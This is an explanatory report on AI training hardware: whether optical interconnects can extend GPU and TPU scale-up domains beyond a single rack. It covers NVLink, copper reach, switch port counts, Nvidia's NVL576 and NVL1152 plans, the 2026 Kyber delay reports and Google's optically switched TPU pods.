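# Would optical links extend AI training domains beyond a single rack?

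## What is a scale-up domain, and why does it usually end at the rack?

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. A very fast network joins the chips into small groups, of at most 72 GPUs in the systems Nvidia ships today, and a slower network joins the groups into a cluster. The fast network mostly runs over copper cable and stops at the edge of one rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Light in a glass fibre travels much farther than an electrical signal in copper, so manufacturers now plan to build larger groups with optical links.

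### One training step

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers (the forward pass), measure the error of the predictions, work back through the layers to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass), and update the parameters.

A large model does not fit on one chip. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university and industry engineers, calculates the hardware needed to train Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 6.5 terabytes in total, because the chips store gradients and the optimizer's running records as well as the weights. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, of which the survey counts 80% as usable, so this data alone fills 102 GPUs. Training the model in 60 days would take far more, about 18,500 H100s running at 40%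 of peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

Engineers therefore split the work, usually in several ways at once:

- Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications within a layer among several chips.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers.
- Data parallelism gives copies of the model different batches of data and combines the gradients they produce.
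- Expert parallelism spreads the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model over different chips; in such a model each token, a word or piece of a word, passes through only a few of these "experts".

Each split creates traffic between GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, for example, eight GPUs each multiply their own slice of a matrix, and each ends up with only part of a sum. They must add their parts and all receive the total before the next operation can start. This exchange is an all-reduce, one of the operations called collectives, in which every chip in a group must take part. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) stress in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* that no chip can finish a collective until every chip has contributed its data.

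A simple formula gives the time of such an exchange once all the chips are ready:

T ≈ r·α + D/B

Here r is the number of sequential rounds, α the fixed delay of each round, D the data each chip sends, and B the bandwidth. Xu and colleagues apply the formula to Llama 3.1 with 8,192 tokens in flight. To sum a 268-megabyte tensor across eight GPUs with the common ring method, each GPU sends about 470 megabytes. Doing that in one to two milliseconds requires 235 to 470 gigabytes per second from every GPU. Over a 400 Gb/s network card, which moves 50 gigabytes per second, the same exchange would take more than nine milliseconds. With two exchanges in each of the model's 126 layers, the forward pass would spend a quarter to half a second on communication at the faster rates and about 2.4 seconds over the network card.

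### Two networks

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by a fabric (the links, the switches and their protocols) fast enough for each chip to read and write the others' memory directly. The scale-out network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins many such domains into a cluster. The names come from the old choice between buying a bigger server (scale up) and buying more servers (scale out), which Finn (2026) recalls in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*. Nvidia's scale-up link is NVLink, and the switch chip that connects those links is NVSwitch.

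Writers disagree about whether a scale-up domain must fit within one enclosure. Devraj and colleagues define it as GPUs within one server or rack. Xu and colleagues count a fabric as scale-up if it reaches enough accelerators for the workload, gives each enough bandwidth and completes collectives fast enough, even if it crosses racks. Their definition suits the question of optical links better because it treats the rack boundary as a feature of current hardware.

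Each GPU in Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, can send data nine times as fast inside the scale-up domain as outside it. This gap is easy to misread from product sheets because the two bandwidths are stated differently. Nvidia gives 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU, counting both directions. *Vera Rubin*, an analysis of the rack's design by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), gives the scale-out bandwidth as 1.6 terabits per second, counting one direction. Converted to terabytes per second in one direction, the figures are 1.8 inside the domain and 0.2 outside it.

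Measurements on the previous generation show a somewhat wider gap. In *Demystifying NVSHMEM*, a study from ETH Zürich and Nvidia, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed transfers between B200 GPUs in the same eight-GPU server and between GPUs in different servers, where each transfer went through one 400 Gb/s InfiniBand card. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Lightmatter, which sells optical interconnects, gives typical values for energy and size.

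| | Scale-up domain | Scale-out network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs joined | under 1,024 | over 100,000 | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
| Bandwidth per GPU, one way, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 1.8 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | Nvidia; Chu and colleagues |
| Large write, measured on B200 | 672 GB/s | 49 GB/s | Ma and colleagues |
| 512-byte write, measured on B200 | 2.5 µs | 20.4 µs | Ma and colleagues |
| Typical network latency | 0.1–0.25 µs | 2–10 µs | Bernadskiy and colleagues |
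| Energy per bit | under 5 pJ | 16 pJ | Bernadskiy and colleagues |

The two latency rows differ presumably because the measured times cover the whole operation from the GPU program's side, including issuing the write and confirming its completion. Multiplying energy per bit by bandwidth gives power, so one picojoule (pJ) per bit at one terabit per second is one watt. Finn puts NVLink over copper at roughly 4 pJ/bit, which comes to about 58 watts per GPU at Blackwell's 14.4 terabits per second.

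Many clusters have scale-up domains much smaller than a rack. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports results from a cluster of recent B300 GPUs in servers of eight, where any parallel group larger than eight has to cross InfiniBand. The paper cautions against comparing these results directly with those from a 72-GPU rack. It also notes that the cluster's scale-out network, at 800 Gb/s per GPU, is unusually good, so methods that perform well on it may do worse elsewhere.

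### What "coherent" means

People in the industry sometimes call a scale-up domain a "coherent domain". The phrase suggests more than most of these systems deliver.

What they do deliver is direct access to remote memory. A program on one GPU can fetch a number from another GPU's memory with an ordinary load instruction, as if the number were in its own. In the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack, any GPU can load any byte of the rack's 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, as Finn notes. Ma and colleagues trace how NVSHMEM, an Nvidia communication library, arranges this. Every GPU sets aside a region of memory with the same layout and maps the regions of its reachable peers into its own range of addresses. To find the remote copy of an object, the library takes the object's offset within the local region and adds it to the address where the peer's region begins:

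remote address = peer base + (local address − local base)

The GPU then reads or writes that address. For a GPU outside the domain, the library does the same calculation, but the local GPU cannot read or write the resulting address directly. It has to write a request either for the network card or for a processor thread that operates the card on its behalf.

Hardware cache coherence is a stronger property. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If two chips cache the same item and one changes it, the other's copy is out of date. Cache-coherent hardware finds and corrects such copies automatically. Without cache coherence, software must enforce the order of memory operations. NVSHMEM, for instance, provides a "fence", which keeps writes to one destination in order, and a "quiet", which waits until earlier writes are complete and visible.

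Xu and colleagues list coherence across hundreds of accelerators as an open problem. Broadcasting each change to every chip creates traffic that grows with the domain, while keeping a directory of which chip holds what takes a lot of storage. So a larger scale-up domain need not be one large coherent memory. Google's TPU accelerators do not even use remote loads. Their compiler schedules every exchange in advance, but engineers still class the links between TPUs as a scale-up fabric.

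### Why copper reaches only about a metre

An NVLink is a bundle of wire pairs, or lanes. At each end, a circuit called a SerDes converts the chip's slow parallel data into one very fast signal, or back again. Much of the growth in bandwidth has come from faster lanes, which went from 20 Gb/s per pair in 2016 to 200 Gb/s by 2024.

Faster signals fade over a shorter distance in a wire. At high frequency, the current crowds into a thin layer at the surface of the conductor, where the signal loses more energy to resistance and roughness. The insulation also absorbs part of the signal's electromagnetic field and turns it into heat. The receiver can amplify the weakened signal, but it amplifies the noise too.

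The standards body IEEE set a target of at least two metres for passive copper cable at 100 Gb/s per lane and one metre at 200 Gb/s. Bernadskiy and colleagues likewise give about one metre at 224 Gb/s, which refers to the same generation of circuits as 200 Gb/s, and expect only tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s. Copper traces in chip packages and circuit boards lose more signal than cables do. For these traces, *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review from Hewlett Packard Labs, gives a reach of tens of centimetres once a lane exceeds 100 billion symbols per second, which is about the rate at which 200 Gb/s lanes already run.

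None of these limits is absolute. Finn mentions a demonstration in which the chip company Marvell drove a 224 Gb/s signal through a total of 2.5 metres of copper. Engineers can also add retimers, chips that decode a fading signal and resend it. Finn's rough estimate is that a retimer at each end of the cable raises the energy from about 4 to about 10 pJ/bit. Retimers also add delay. Xu and colleagues conclude that without such help, copper at 200 Gb/s per lane cannot span the usual distance between racks.

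Designers cannot use more lanes and run each one slower, because the chip has no room for them. High-speed connections leave a chip at its edge, and manufacturing equipment limits a single die to about 26 by 33 millimetres, which gives about 120 millimetres of edge. The chip's own memory takes up much of that. Computing power grows with a chip's area while its connections grow only with its perimeter, so designers turn to faster lanes with each generation. The rack has no room for more lanes either. LightCounting, a market research firm, counted 5,184 copper cables in the first NVL72.

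Nvidia found a way around both problems for Vera Rubin. According to Chu and colleagues, each pair of wires now carries about 224 Gb/s in each direction at the same time. The receiver subtracts the signal its own end is sending, which leaves the incoming one. This doubles the bandwidth over the same roughly 5,000 cables and still reaches at least a metre. The "448G" figure for these lanes is the sum of both directions, so they avoid the shorter reach of a true 448 Gb/s signal. Both directions are now in use, so the next doubling will need a different method.

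### Density, power and cooling

With a limit of one metre, every GPU in the domain must sit within about a metre of every switch chip it uses. The domain therefore has to fit in one cabinet, or two at most, and the cabinet gets very hot. Chu and colleagues put a Blackwell rack at 120 to 140 kilowatts and a Vera Rubin rack at 180 to 220. When the Blackwell racks arrived, many data centres could not handle even 100 kilowatts in one place, so Nvidia also sold a less dense version. Liquid removed about 85% of the heat from the Blackwell rack's compute trays, and air removed the rest. In Vera Rubin, liquid removes all of it, and even the metal bar that distributes current through the rack, rated above 5,000 amperes, needs liquid cooling.

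Optical links would let engineers spread the same GPUs over more floor space, but in 2024 they needed too much power. Nvidia said then that driving one rack's NVLink connections through pluggable optical modules would take 20 kilowatts, in a rack with a budget of about 120 kilowatts, which would leave less power for the processors. Bernadskiy and colleagues, who argue for optics, point out that copper is partly responsible for this shortage of power because it forces the chips close together. Their argument holds only if optical links become efficient enough to use less power than spreading out the chips would free up.

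### Switch radix

Even if cables could be any length, a domain's size would still be limited. Each switch has a fixed number of ports, called its radix, which caps how many chips one layer of switches can connect.

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 rack with 18 switch chips and 18 NVLink ports on each GPU, with one link from every GPU to every switch chip. Each switch chip therefore needs 72 ports, one per GPU, and any GPU can reach any other through a single switch chip. Adding switch chips to this layout would give every GPU more bandwidth but would not make room for more GPUs. Vera Rubin doubled the number of switch chips to 36, and its domain stayed at 72 GPUs.

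Designers can fit more GPUs into a domain in several ways, each with a drawback. They can build switches with more ports, or split each port into slower ones, but splitting leaves the chip's total capacity unchanged, so each GPU gets less bandwidth. They can also add a second layer, in which "leaf" switches use half their ports for GPUs and half for "spine" switches above them. With 72-port switches, this could in principle connect 72 × 36 = 2,592 GPUs at full bandwidth. Messages between GPUs on different leaf switches would then pass through three switches instead of one, which adds delay and makes collisions with other traffic more likely. Google avoids large switches by linking each TPU to its neighbours in a grid whose edges wrap around, but messages between distant chips then take many hops.

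Fibre allows longer links, but a domain of several hundred GPUs also needs bigger switches or more layers of them.

### Three ways to attach optics

Data sent over an optical link starts and ends as an electrical signal, and a transceiver at each end converts between electricity and light. The main designs differ in how far the signal travels over copper to reach the transceiver.

A pluggable module is a replaceable transceiver at the edge of a server or switch. The signal degrades as it crosses the circuit board to the module, so the module contains a signal processor to restore it. The processor uses power and adds delay. But a technician can swap out a failed module, and modules from different makers work together.

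Linear pluggable optics (LPO) keeps the replaceable module and removes its processor. This saves power, but the SerDes on the host chip must then drive the signal the whole way, so engineers have to design the module and host together.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the transceiver into the switch or processor package and leaves only millimetres of electrical path, so more bandwidth fits along each millimetre of chip edge. Repair becomes harder because a technician cannot unplug part of the package. Lasers are sensitive to heat and fail more often than copper connections, so designers often put the laser outside the package in a separate, replaceable unit called an external laser source.

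### From 8 GPUs to 72

Nvidia has needed none of these inside a domain so far. It introduced NVLink in 2016 and used it to join eight GPUs in a server called the DGX-1. Each GPU had only four links, so it connected directly to four of the others, and some transfers took two hops. The switch chip arrived in 2018. According to Nvidia's own history, it let every GPU in a group of eight reach every other at 300 gigabytes per second. The DGX-2, a server from the same year, joined sixteen GPUs. The usual domain size then stayed at eight for two more generations, while bandwidth per GPU tripled to 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

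Nvidia expanded the domain to 72 GPUs in 2024, when it made the rack its basic unit in place of the server and filled most of the space that a metre of copper can reach. Bandwidth doubled to 1,800 gigabytes per second in the same generation. Vera Rubin, now in full production, has doubled it again but kept the domain at 72 GPUs. The next size on Nvidia's roadmap is 576 GPUs in eight racks, partly joined by optical links.

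## What has Nvidia announced for domains larger than a rack, and how firm is it?

In a technical post for its annual GTC conference in March 2026, Nvidia described two systems that join several racks into a single NVLink domain: NVL576, with 576 GPUs, and NVL1152, with 1,152. Nvidia has built a working prototype of NVL576 using older GPUs, but NVL1152 is still only a plan.

### The roadmap by generation

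Nvidia's roadmap covers three generations of GPU and two rack designs. Rubin is already in full production, Rubin Ultra is due in 2027, and Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, puts Feynman in 2028. Today's rack, which the industry calls Oberon, holds 72 GPUs, and its successor, Kyber, holds 144. Kyber's trays stand upright so that more of them fit, and they plug into a large circuit board instead of Oberon's bundles of cable.

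Rubin currently comes in only one size, the NVL72. In July 2026, Nvidia reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had measured the NVL72's performance on live hardware.

Nvidia plans to offer Rubin Ultra in three sizes: 72 GPUs in an Oberon rack, 144 in a Kyber rack, or 576 in eight Oberon racks. The largest would use both copper and optical links. In *Nvidia*, their review of the conference for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) expect copper inside each rack and co-packaged optics (CPO) between the switches of different racks. For Feynman, Nvidia plans to join eight Kyber racks in the same way, for a total of 1,152 GPUs.

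| System | Size | Links | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, one Oberon rack | Copper | In production |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 72 GPUs, one Oberon rack | Copper | Plan for 2027 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 GPUs, one Kyber rack | Copper | Prototype rack shown; planned for 2027, reportedly now 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 GPUs, eight Oberon racks | Copper inside racks, optical between them | Plan; working prototype with older GPUs |
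| Feynman NVL1152 | 1,152 GPUs, eight Kyber racks | Optical between racks; inside them, unsettled | Plan for 2028 |

The NVL576 prototype, Polyphe, uses GB200 hardware from the Blackwell generation. Nvidia describes it as fully functional but gives no measurements. Patel and colleagues report that pluggable modules join its racks. They think the commercial NVL576 is much more likely to use CPO, partly because pluggables made an earlier version of the idea too expensive. Polyphe is therefore good evidence that NVLink can run across eight racks, but much weaker evidence that Nvidia can manufacture the CPO it would probably sell.

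One other Nvidia product, the Groq 3 LPX, links chips in different racks, and it can do so over copper. Each LPX rack holds 256 LPUs, inference chips whose design Nvidia licensed from the start-up Groq. Patel and colleagues describe a chain of up to four such racks. Each LPU has 90 lanes to other chips in its own rack but only four lanes, of 100 Gb/s each, to other racks. At that speed, cables with built-in signal electronics can cover the distance. But 400 Gb/s per chip is a small fraction of the 14,400 Gb/s that NVLink gives a Rubin GPU in each direction, and the LPX is for running finished models, not training them.

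### What the number in the name counts

At GTC in March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the name "NVL576" to announce a different system, a single Kyber rack of Rubin Ultra GPUs. DatacenterDynamics reported that it would draw about 600 kilowatts and arrive in the second half of 2027. Nvidia was then counting dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a GPU package. heise online explains in *Kyber Rack* (2026) that the rack had 144 packages with four compute dies each, for a total of 576.

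Nvidia applied the same rule to the first Rubin rack and called it NVL144. SemiAnalysis complained at the time that the rack still held 72 packages, as the Blackwell rack did. Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages and now calls the rack NVL72, but some of its pages still use the old count. One post has an editor's note about the new name but still describes Kyber as connecting "576 Rubin Ultra GPUs".

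A 2025 article about NVL576 therefore describes an earlier version of today's NVL144, a one-rack copper system. It isn't evidence that Nvidia was then planning an optical domain or one with 576 packages.

In its March 2026 post, Nvidia also presents a "Vera Rubin POD", a group of 40 racks that is easy to confuse with NVL1152 because it has 1,152 Rubin GPUs. The POD's GPUs sit in 16 separate NVL72 domains joined by an Ethernet or InfiniBand network, while NVL1152 would put the same number of GPUs in one domain.

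### Why 576 GPUs need a second layer of switches

The Kyber rack gets to 144 GPUs with one layer of switches. Patel and colleagues give the figures behind this. Each Rubin Ultra GPU has 72 NVLink lanes, and each lane carries 200 Gb/s in each direction, for a total of 14.4 Tb/s. Each switch chip has 144 ports of 200 Gb/s, or 28.8 Tb/s. The number of switch chips follows:

144 GPUs × 72 lanes = 10,368 lanes

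10,368 lanes ÷ 144 ports = 72 switch chips

As in the NVL72, every GPU connects directly to every switch chip.

Nvidia's August 2025 slides list the Blackwell switch chip at 7.2 terabytes per second over 72 ports, counting both directions, or 28.8 terabits per second each way (NVIDIA, 2025). The Kyber switch has the same total capacity but divides it among twice as many ports, each half as fast. Nvidia makes up for the slower ports by using 72 switch chips, compared with 18 in a Blackwell rack.

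Nvidia cannot connect 576 GPUs through a single layer of its current switches, because each switch would need 576 ports. If Nvidia split today's switch into that many ports, each would run at 50 Gb/s, and each GPU would need 288 lanes to keep its bandwidth. That is four times as many lanes as now, and the edge of the chip has no room for them. If the ports stayed at 200 Gb/s, the switch would need a capacity of 115.2 Tb/s, four times the present figure.

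Switches of nearly that size exist. Nvidia's Spectrum-6, an Ethernet switch for the scale-out network, handles 102.4 Tb/s over 512 lanes and has its optics in the package. It would still fall short of 576 ports, and an NVLink switch also adds up data for collectives as the data passes through. In its 2025 slides, Nvidia stresses that it makes the NVLink switch chip as a single die to keep delay low, whereas some versions of Spectrum-6 use several chips.

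So Nvidia has chosen two layers for NVL576. To keep every GPU's full bandwidth between racks using only the 144-port switch, each leaf switch would use 72 ports for GPUs and 72 for spine switches. A rack's 72 GPUs have 5,184 lanes in total, so each rack would need 72 leaf switches, and the eight racks would need 576. These would have 41,472 lanes to the spine layer, which would need another 288 switches.

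Patel and colleagues suspect that the next NVLink switch will have twice the capacity and twice the ports, though they concede that supplier evidence points the other way. The same calculation with a 288-port switch gives a much smaller system.

| 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs, 14.4 Tb/s each | Switch chips | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate NVL72 racks, 144-port switches | 288 | 0.5 |
| One two-layer domain, 144-port switches | 864 | 1.5 |
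| One two-layer domain, 288-port switches | 432 | 0.75 |

With the smaller switch, joining the racks triples the number of switch chips, in addition to the cost of the lasers. A customer also couldn't buy eight ordinary NVL72 racks and add fibre later, because the GPUs in a one-layer rack use all 5,184 ports on its 36 switch chips. An NVL576 rack therefore needs different switch trays.

Nvidia calls NVL576 "all-to-all", meaning any GPU can reach any other over NVLink, but the post does not give the bandwidth each GPU keeps between racks. Nvidia could use fewer switches and optics by installing fewer links between racks than the GPUs could fill. With half as many, each GPU would get half its bandwidth whenever all of them sent data to other racks at once. A domain with few links between racks would be much less useful for training than one might expect from its 576 GPUs.

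Switch port counts also limit copper designs. Patel and colleagues describe an NVL288 that Nvidia's suppliers have explored but Nvidia has not announced. It would join two side-by-side Kyber racks with a copper backplane. A single layer of 144-port switches cannot connect all 288 GPUs, so the designers would have to wait for a larger switch or accept less bandwidth between the racks. Patel and colleagues estimate that the design could need up to 20,736 additional wire pairs at full bandwidth.

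### Copper or light inside NVL1152

Nvidia has given two accounts of the optics in NVL1152. In the technical post, Nvidia says Kyber will use "direct optical interconnects for rack-to-rack scale-up" and doesn't mention replacing the copper inside each rack. But Patel and colleagues report that Huang told financial analysts the day after the keynote that the Feynman NVL1152 would be "all CPO". He may have meant that every NVLink connection would be optical, including those from GPU to switch within a rack, or only that all the optics in the system would be co-packaged rather than pluggable.

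In a two-layer network at full bandwidth, as many lanes run between the GPUs and the leaf switches as between the leaf and spine switches. Making both sets optical instead of one would double the number of optical links, and both the GPU packages and the switches would need optics.

Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to keep copper between GPU and switch inside the rack for the Feynman generation, because of manufacturing difficulty, cost and reliability. They call this their base case and warn that it could easily change, since the product is years away. They also see a case for optics inside the rack, because a true 448 Gb/s electrical lane has a very short reach and would take too much power and chip edge. A short connection from the GPU to an optical engine beside it would avoid much of this. On either reading of Huang's remark, the links between racks are optical.

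### The July 2026 dispute

On 5 July 2026 SemiAnalysis questioned much of the Rubin Ultra roadmap in a thread on X. According to Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026), the firm said that Kyber NVL144 had been delayed by more than 12 months, into 2028, and blamed the midplane, the circuit board at the centre of the rack.

The midplane sits between the compute trays and the switch trays, and every NVLink connection in the rack runs through it. Trade analyses that Tom's Hardware cites describe a board of nearly a square metre with 78 layers, which the manufacturer makes by laminating three 26-layer sections together. The copper lines are at most 25 micrometres apart. Nvidia wants the board because the alternative is an enormous amount of cable. By the lane count above, one Kyber rack needs 10,368 wire pairs, twice as many as an NVL72. (Tom's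 Hardware also describes the midplane as connecting eight racks. That is a confusion with NVL576; the midplane is inside a single Kyber rack.)

SemiAnalysis reported that a fallback had failed as well. Nvidia had designed NVL72x2, which joined two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper, but cancelled it after cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden" (quoted in The Next Web, *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, 2026). Optical systems could meet the same objection, because the same customers would have to run NVL576's eight racks as one unit, although fibre would at least let them place the racks in ordinary rows.

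*SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, 龙's detailed account of the thread for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that SemiAnalysis also expected NVL576 to come late or in small volumes because of problems with CPO, and did not expect a production-ready NVLink switch with CPO before Feynman. In March, Patel and colleagues had already described NVL576 as a low-volume system for testing and had expected volume production of optical NVLink to begin with NVL1152. In a later summary that the investor site Coinlive relayed second-hand, SemiAnalysis put mass production of CPO in general at 2028 to 2029 and pointed to low yields in attaching the optical engines.

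SemiAnalysis said that Nvidia had dropped the four-die version of Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version with about half the performance. Wccftech, a hardware news site that relies heavily on rumours, attributes the change to poor yields and to warping in such large packages. It expects Nvidia to recover the lost performance by mounting more of the smaller packages on each board. If the two-die version ships, the 576 packages in the new eight-rack system would contain 1,152 compute dies, only twice as many as in the single rack that Nvidia called NVL576 in 2025.

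An Nvidia representative told Tom's Hardware on 6 July, "Our roadmap is intact." The company did not answer follow-up questions, so it was unclear whether this meant the dates it had announced in March or a later revision. In *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, a report for the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, Li (2026) treats Nvidia's response as a denial of the delay.

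In Tokyo on 15 July, Huang rejected reports of trouble with a specialised circuit board, according to the Miami Herald. But he was quoted as saying that Vera Rubin was already in production, and nobody had reported a delay to its NVL72 rack. Shilov (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang had not addressed the reported delay to Kyber. As of mid-July, Nvidia had neither given a new date for Kyber nor publicly repeated the old one.

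The case for a Kyber delay rests mostly on one firm, SemiAnalysis. Many outlets carried the story, and The Decoder reported that the shares of Asian suppliers fell sharply, but the outlets and investors were reacting to the same thread. Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact on Nvidia's long-term rack*, also for Digitimes, found that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on Nvidia's chip roadmap or market position. That could be true even if Kyber is a year late, because Nvidia can sell more Oberon racks in the meantime, as SemiAnalysis predicted. Nvidia could have ended the argument by repeating a delivery date but gave only a general assurance, which makes some delay to Kyber more likely than not.

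NVL576 needs the optics and the new switch trays, but it uses Oberon racks, which Nvidia already makes in volume, so problems with the Kyber midplane need not delay it. NVL1152 needs the optics, the new switch trays and Kyber. If SemiAnalysis is right on every point, the largest Rubin Ultra domain that customers can buy in quantity in 2027 will have 72 GPUs, the same as in 2024, and Nvidia will not sell optical domains in volume until 2028 at the earliest.

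Kyber was Nvidia's attempt to double the domain without any optical links, but it required a midplane circuit board that suppliers apparently struggle to make. If copper is this hard at 144 GPUs, Nvidia has more reason to move to optics, though that doesn't mean the optics will be ready sooner.

### AMD and the companies that use NVLink

SemiAnalysis argued in the July thread that the gap in Nvidia's roadmap gives AMD and Google a chance to offer larger domains than Rubin Ultra. Google's TPU domains already span many racks. AMD's contender, the MI500X accelerator, is also still only planned. Wccftech places the MI500 series in the second half of 2027, when Kyber was originally due, but that date comes from rumour. AMD faces the same limits on copper reach and switch ports, so a delay at Nvidia does not by itself give AMD a larger domain.

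Nvidia has begun to open NVLink to chips that other companies design, through a programme called NVLink Fusion. Its 2025 slides show the main parts, including a circuit that translates between a processor's internal connections and NVLink. The link to the other company's design uses UCIe, a standard for joining separate pieces of silicon inside one package. A company that builds its accelerator this way gets Nvidia's switch trays and communication software, along with the limit of 72 ports per switch. If Nvidia later extends NVLink over fibre, these companies could also build larger domains without developing their own scale-up network.

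## Which optical domains larger than a rack already run?

Google and Huawei have both built scale-up domains that cross racks over optical links. Google has run such domains since 2020, and the system it sells today has up to 9,216 chips, many more than Huawei's. But Google connects each chip only to its neighbours, while Huawei's fabric lets any chip exchange data with any other at the same speed, as Nvidia's does. Huawei's system is therefore closer to what Nvidia plans.

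### Why Google turned to optics

Google connected 256 of its second-generation accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), in a flat torus, a grid in which every row and column closes into a ring. It then connected 1,024 third-generation TPUs the same way, but some of the links that closed the rings were too long for copper, so Google made them optical. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that an optical link cost more than ten times as much as an electrical one. For the fourth generation, Google wanted to connect 4,096 chips, which meant even more long links.

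The fixed wiring also meant that a job needing 256 chips could run only when 256 adjacent chips were idle and working. For the same reason, Google could not use a new machine until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable, so one late part delayed the whole machine.

For TPU v4, Google kept copper inside the rack and put switchable optical links between racks.

### Copper blocks joined by mirrors

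The basic unit is a block of 64 chips in a 4×4×4 cube. Google considered a 512-chip block but chose the smaller one because 64 chips and their 16 host computers fit in one rack. Each chip has six links, two along each dimension of the cube. Links between chips in the same block are electrical. The 96 links that leave the rack, 16 from each face of the cube, are optical.

Google still uses this block in Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU. Makhija (2025), in *TPU Rack Overview*, lists 96 fibre links, 80 copper cables and 64 circuit-board traces for each Ironwood rack. An electrical link takes up a port on two chips in the rack and a fibre link takes up one, which accounts for every port:

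64 chips × 6 ports = 384 = 2 × (80 + 64) + 96

So only a quarter of the ports need optics, which is a large part of why Google's optics are cheap relative to the rest of the machine. Jouppi and colleagues put the whole optical fabric of TPU v4, including modules, fibre and switches, at under 5% of the system's cost and under 3% of its power.

The fibres run to optical circuit switches, which redirect light between fibres without converting it to electrical signals. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata et al., 2023) describes Google's version, Palomar. Light from a fibre enters the switch as a narrow beam. A tiny tilting mirror reflects the beam to a second mirror, which steers it into the chosen outgoing fibre. Software uses images from two cameras to correct the mirrors' aim. Because the switch never reads the data, it adds very little delay and does not need replacing when link speeds rise.

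For the same reason, the optical switch cannot route individual packets. It holds a connection between two fibres until software moves the mirrors, which takes milliseconds. A small electrical switch on each TPU forwards packets from chip to chip until they reach their destination.

A TPU v4 pod (Google's word for one of these domains) has 4,096 chips in 64 cube-shaped blocks, connected through 48 optical switches. Each block has 96 optical links. Matching links from opposite faces of a block go to the same switch so that it can join them to close a ring. With two links from each block going to each switch, the pod needs 96 ÷ 2 = 48 switches. The 64 blocks use all 128 working ports on each switch, which also has eight spares.

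### How a job gets its chips

Most jobs don't need a whole pod. Users ask for a "slice", a smaller torus with the shape they want. If the slice is bigger than one block, each side must be a multiple of four chips. Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, describe what happens next:

1. Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, chooses enough free blocks. They can be anywhere in the pod.
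2. A program called the Pod Manager has the optical switches turn their mirrors to join those blocks in the requested shape.
3. Every machine runs a health check. If one fails, Borg chooses different blocks.
4. A software library gives each chip a forwarding table, which lists the link to use for each destination.
5. The compiler divides the model among the chips and schedules their exchanges.

Google's report on its Gemini models, reposted by HackerNoon, says that reconfiguring the blocks takes around ten seconds. The mirrors then stay in place for the rest of the job, and no other job can use the slice's links.

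A domain of 4,096 chips was larger than most jobs needed. When Jouppi and colleagues sampled one day's slices in November 2022, about 29% had fewer than 64 chips, and only about 12% had 1,024 or more. But Google's biggest training run of the period, Gemini Ultra, needed more than one pod, so Google joined several pods in multiple data centres over its ordinary scale-out network.

### How Google bypasses a failed block

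When monitoring software finds a fault, it alerts Borg, which warns the affected job. The job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, if it still can. Google takes the faulty block out of service for repair, connects a healthy one in its place, and restarts the job from the latest checkpoint. The job stops, but one broken machine leaves the pod short by at most 64 chips while technicians repair it.

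A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose each of the pod's 1,024 host computers works 99% of the time and fails independently. The chance that all work at once is 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 30,000. A block needs only 16 hosts, so it is fully working 0.99¹⁶ of the time, or about 85%. On average, 54 of the 64 blocks are usable, and any 48 of them can form a slice of 3,072 chips.

Swapping in spare blocks requires keeping some capacity idle. Google kept a few blocks in each pod on standby while it trained Gemini Ultra. An eight-rack NVLink domain would also need spares, but it could swap them in without mirrors because any GPU in it can already reach any other.

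A failed optical switch is harder to deal with because every block in the pod has links through it. Google's software routes around the missing links. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (Green, Yuki and Thottethodi, 2026) explains that packets whose usual path has failed first take a few hops through neighbouring chips. Zu and colleagues report that, with this rerouting, TPU v4 pods were available 99.98% of the time and hardware outages affected about 1% of training jobs.

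### Ironwood and the eighth generation

Ironwood is the newest TPU that customers can use. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* calls its pod "a single domain". Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives the pod size as 9,216 chips in 144 blocks, 128 times as many chips as an NVL72. Each chip has six links, and each link carries 200 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, for a total of 1,200. A chip can therefore send 600 gigabytes per second, a third of what a GPU in Vera Rubin can.

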